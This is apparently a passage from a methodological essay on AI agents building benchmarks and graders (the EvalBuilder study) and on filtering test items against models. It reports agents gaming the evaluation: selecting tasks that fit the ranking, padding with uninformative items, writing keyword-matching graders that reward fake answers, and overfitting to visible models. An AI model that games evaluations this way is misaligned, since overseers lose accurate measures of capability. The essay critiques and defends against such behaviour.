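| SWE-bench | GPT-5.4 | 55% | 68% | +8 | 0.20 |
| SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% | 68% | +22 | 0.27 |
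| Terminal-Bench | GLM-5.2 | 38% | 58% | +28 | 0.26 |
| Terminal-Bench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67% | 58% | +13 | 0.88 |
| Terminal-Bench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57% | 33% | +34 | 0.12 |
| Terminal-Bench | GPT-5.4 | 52% | 42% | +16 | 0.06 |
| Terminal-Bench | Claude Opus 4.7 | 62% | 75% | −21 | 0.64 |

Pooled across the ten benchmarks, the agents ordered 56% of visible pairs correctly and 51% of pairs with a held-out model, little better than the 50% expected by chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's SWE-bench substitute put most pairs of models in the wrong order even though its scores had almost no bias.

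Zhu and colleagues highlight DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fall from 70% to 14% on SWE-bench and the better held-out results of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. These figures are less informative than they look because they depend on only three held-out models. Ranking one of them at the wrong end can reverse up to nine pairs. If the three held-out models lead the original ranking, a benchmark that ordered all ten models at random would have a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points on these pairs. A result of 68% is therefore unremarkable, and even 14% could be due to chance when it is the worst of ten results.

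The better results also have flaws. Claude's grading code for SWE-bench included a penalty based on stored verdicts about the visible models' earlier answers. The held-out models had no stored verdicts, so the penalty never applied to them. If they are also the strongest models, this error would have helped rank them correctly. Claude Opus 4.7 was also one of the three held-out models, so it was evaluated on its own test. In a SWE-bench run by GPT-5.4, the service labelled Kimi K2.5 was running Kimi K2.6, so one of the supposedly unseen models had been visible.

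### What happened to the gains

The visible pairs give clearer evidence because the same seven models appear during construction and in the final check. This table covers the runs whose progress Zhu and colleagues describe in most detail.

| Run | Early version | Best saved version | Final version, fresh answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SWE-bench | 60% | 90% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, SWE-bench | 35% | 80% | 50% |
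| GLM-5.2, SWE-bench | 65% | 75% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Terminal-Bench | 38% | 90% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Terminal-Bench | 29% | 29% | 57% |

GLM-5.2's score rose from 65% to 75% between its second and third rounds, a gain of two pairs out of the 20 usable pairs that the seven visible models make on SWE-bench. In the third round, the agent tried seven ways of weighting its grading methods. They got 70% of pairs right on average, and the agent kept one that got 75%. It also replaced some incomplete answers, so the weights don't account for the whole rise. The later fall to 55% comes from the same run, but the grading changed again after the third round, so the fall doesn't measure the effect of fresh answers alone.

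Selection error could produce gains of this size without any real progress. If ten benchmarks each rank seven models at random, the best benchmark will order about 74% of the model pairs correctly on average. More tasks would make each model's score more precise, but the benchmark would still be fitted to only seven models.

In the last row of the table, DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran out of time without improving its first saved version for Terminal-Bench, and apparently submitted it unchanged. New answers alone then raised its score from 29% to 57%. An unusually low or high score is likely to be closer to average on a second measurement.

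Some of the losses had more specific causes. For SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked nine tasks on which the visible models' scores happened to match the original ranking, then added 31 on which those models all scored the same, because the rules required at least 40. GPT-5.4's grading code for SWE-bench looked for keywords and signs of code, so it gave high scores to fake answers made up of the right keywords, an empty function and padding. Its code for Terminal-Bench graded answers to only six tasks and gave any answer to the others a score of 0.1. Adding more varied tasks could not have helped unless the code also graded the answers to them.

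The agents fixed real faults. Claude, for example, corrected wrong answer keys and replaced tasks that every visible model had solved. But Zhu and colleagues report no condition without revision and collected fresh answers only for the final versions, so it is unknown whether up to 16 hours of revision produced better benchmarks than the first drafts. The software saved each round, so they could still test this by collecting fresh answers to the first valid version from each run and comparing the results with those for the final version.

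### Filtering against one model

A developer can also fit a test to a model by making the test harder. In an invented example, models A and B each answer 700 of 1,000 items correctly, and both get the same 180 wrong. The developer keeps only the 300 items that A got wrong. On the answers already collected, A now scores zero and B scores 40%, although they are equally able. A would get some of these items right on a second attempt, but it would still score below B if it repeated most of its mistakes.

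In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang and colleagues tested the effect of repeated filtering on 18 models from 2021 or earlier. They trained many simple classifiers on one model's internal representation of the test items, removed the items that most classifiers got right, and repeated the process on the rest. Filtering with the strongest model cut scores on one reasoning test from mostly 80 to 90% to no more than 45%. Nearly every model dropped in rank when its own base model was used for the filtering, except the weakest, which had no room to fall.

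Human annotators were also more likely to have disagreed on the items that remained. Such items may be hard, ambiguous or mislabelled, and Phang and colleagues could not tell which. Filtering can quickly raise the share of items with wrong answer keys. Suppose 50 of 1,000 keys are wrong, and the filtering model gives the keyed answer on 90% of the sound items and 10% of the wrongly keyed ones. Keeping only the items it appears to fail leaves 95 sound items and 45 with wrong keys, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 32%.

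In MMLU-Pro, Li found the same kind of disadvantage for the filtering models, but the filtering did not disturb the whole ranking. Among five of the filtering models and 70 uninvolved models, 261 of 2,775 pairs changed order between the full and filtered question sets, compared with 16 to 39 pairs for random selections of the same number of questions. The extra reversals involved weak models scoring near chance, or the filtering models and their relatives. Pairs of uninvolved models that scored clearly above chance changed order no more often than they would have under random selection.

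*DRBENCHER* (2026) tests agents on research questions that one model both writes and filters. A second filtering with Llama 4 Maverick kept 78.8% of the questions the first model had kept. The paper concludes that the choice of filter affects only the difficulty. This doesn't follow, because the paper does not compare how models rank on the two versions. Llama is also the weaker model, so it would be expected to fail many of the questions that the stronger one failed.

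*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, checked whether the models used in its filtering had an advantage and found no consistent one. Gemini and DeepSeek models, for example, scored below the average for families not used in the filtering. However, these are raw averages, and filtering could help a less safe family without raising its score above the others.

Filtering questions against several models spreads the disadvantage among them. *ARCH-B* (2026) put 2,200 generated questions to four models from different companies and kept the 1,013 that at most two of them answered correctly. People then reviewed all 1,013, including 147 that no model had answered correctly and that might therefore have been faulty. Because the filter removed the questions that most of the four models got right, they averaged only 36% on those sent for review. A fifth model that was not used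 in the filter could score 45% on them without being any better than the other four.

### When only models do the revising

*ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on a small open model, also warns that revision by models alone could reproduce earlier assumptions or miss errors that the models share. The warning draws on the team's experience of building a diagnostic test of 2,503 short items covering 183 narrow abilities. Language models proposed the abilities and drafted the items, answer keys and grading code. The team did not try the process without people, so the warning is an informed judgement rather than a measured effect.

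Researchers therefore set the boundaries between abilities, checked that each item tested only the intended ability, and approved the grading code before using it.

The finished test takes two or three minutes to run, and the team used it to compare training data and settings while developing ZGCM-1. That makes the test useful for finding weaknesses but less suitable for comparing ZGCM-1 with other models. The developers report that ZGCM-1 beat the similarly sized Qwen3-8B by 21 points in arithmetic and 31 in handling long texts. Some of that lead may come from choosing the versions of ZGCM-1 that did well on this test.

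### Safeguards

The easiest safeguard is to freeze the items and the grading code after the last round, then collect fresh answers from every model. This exposes gains that depended on lucky, incomplete or selectively saved answers, as it did in EvalBuilder. Somebody other than the builder should run the check. *GameLogicBench* (2026) uses a separate agent that doesn't see the builder's reasoning and must remeasure every reported figure. According to its instructions, reported and measured figures had disagreed more than once. A person then decides whether to accept the task.

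Fresh answers don't reveal an evaluator's stable preferences or whether a test has been fitted to the models used to build it. Checking for that fitting requires held-out models, preferably from companies that supplied neither the generator nor the visible models. Three are too few, but with 20, a random ordering would have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points in accuracy on the pairs among them, so an accuracy of 70% would be fairly convincing. Models that already have scores on the original benchmark take little work to add. But if a developer revises the test after seeing the held-out result, those models are no longer held out, and the next check needs new ones.

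Held-out models may still share mistakes with the generator and the evaluator, so the developer also needs a sample written or graded by people. They should prepare it before the first round and leave it unused until the last round. For an evaluator, this could be a set of answers with human grades, and for a test, a small set of human-written items measuring the same construct. When Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 items that had not been used to choose them, the average overstatement disappeared and the typical error in the estimated gain fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. That is still too large an error to confirm a small improvement. Doing so would take a few hundred items.

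The developer should also decide in advance when to stop. EvalBuilder ended a run after three rounds without progress, but it measured progress on the visible models, so a lucky round could reset the count and an agent could submit early once its visible score looked good. It is safer to fix the number of rounds and the method of choosing the final version before starting, then use the sealed sample once, to compare that version with the first draft. If the final version does no better, the developer should keep the first draft, unless the revisions corrected faults that a person has confirmed.
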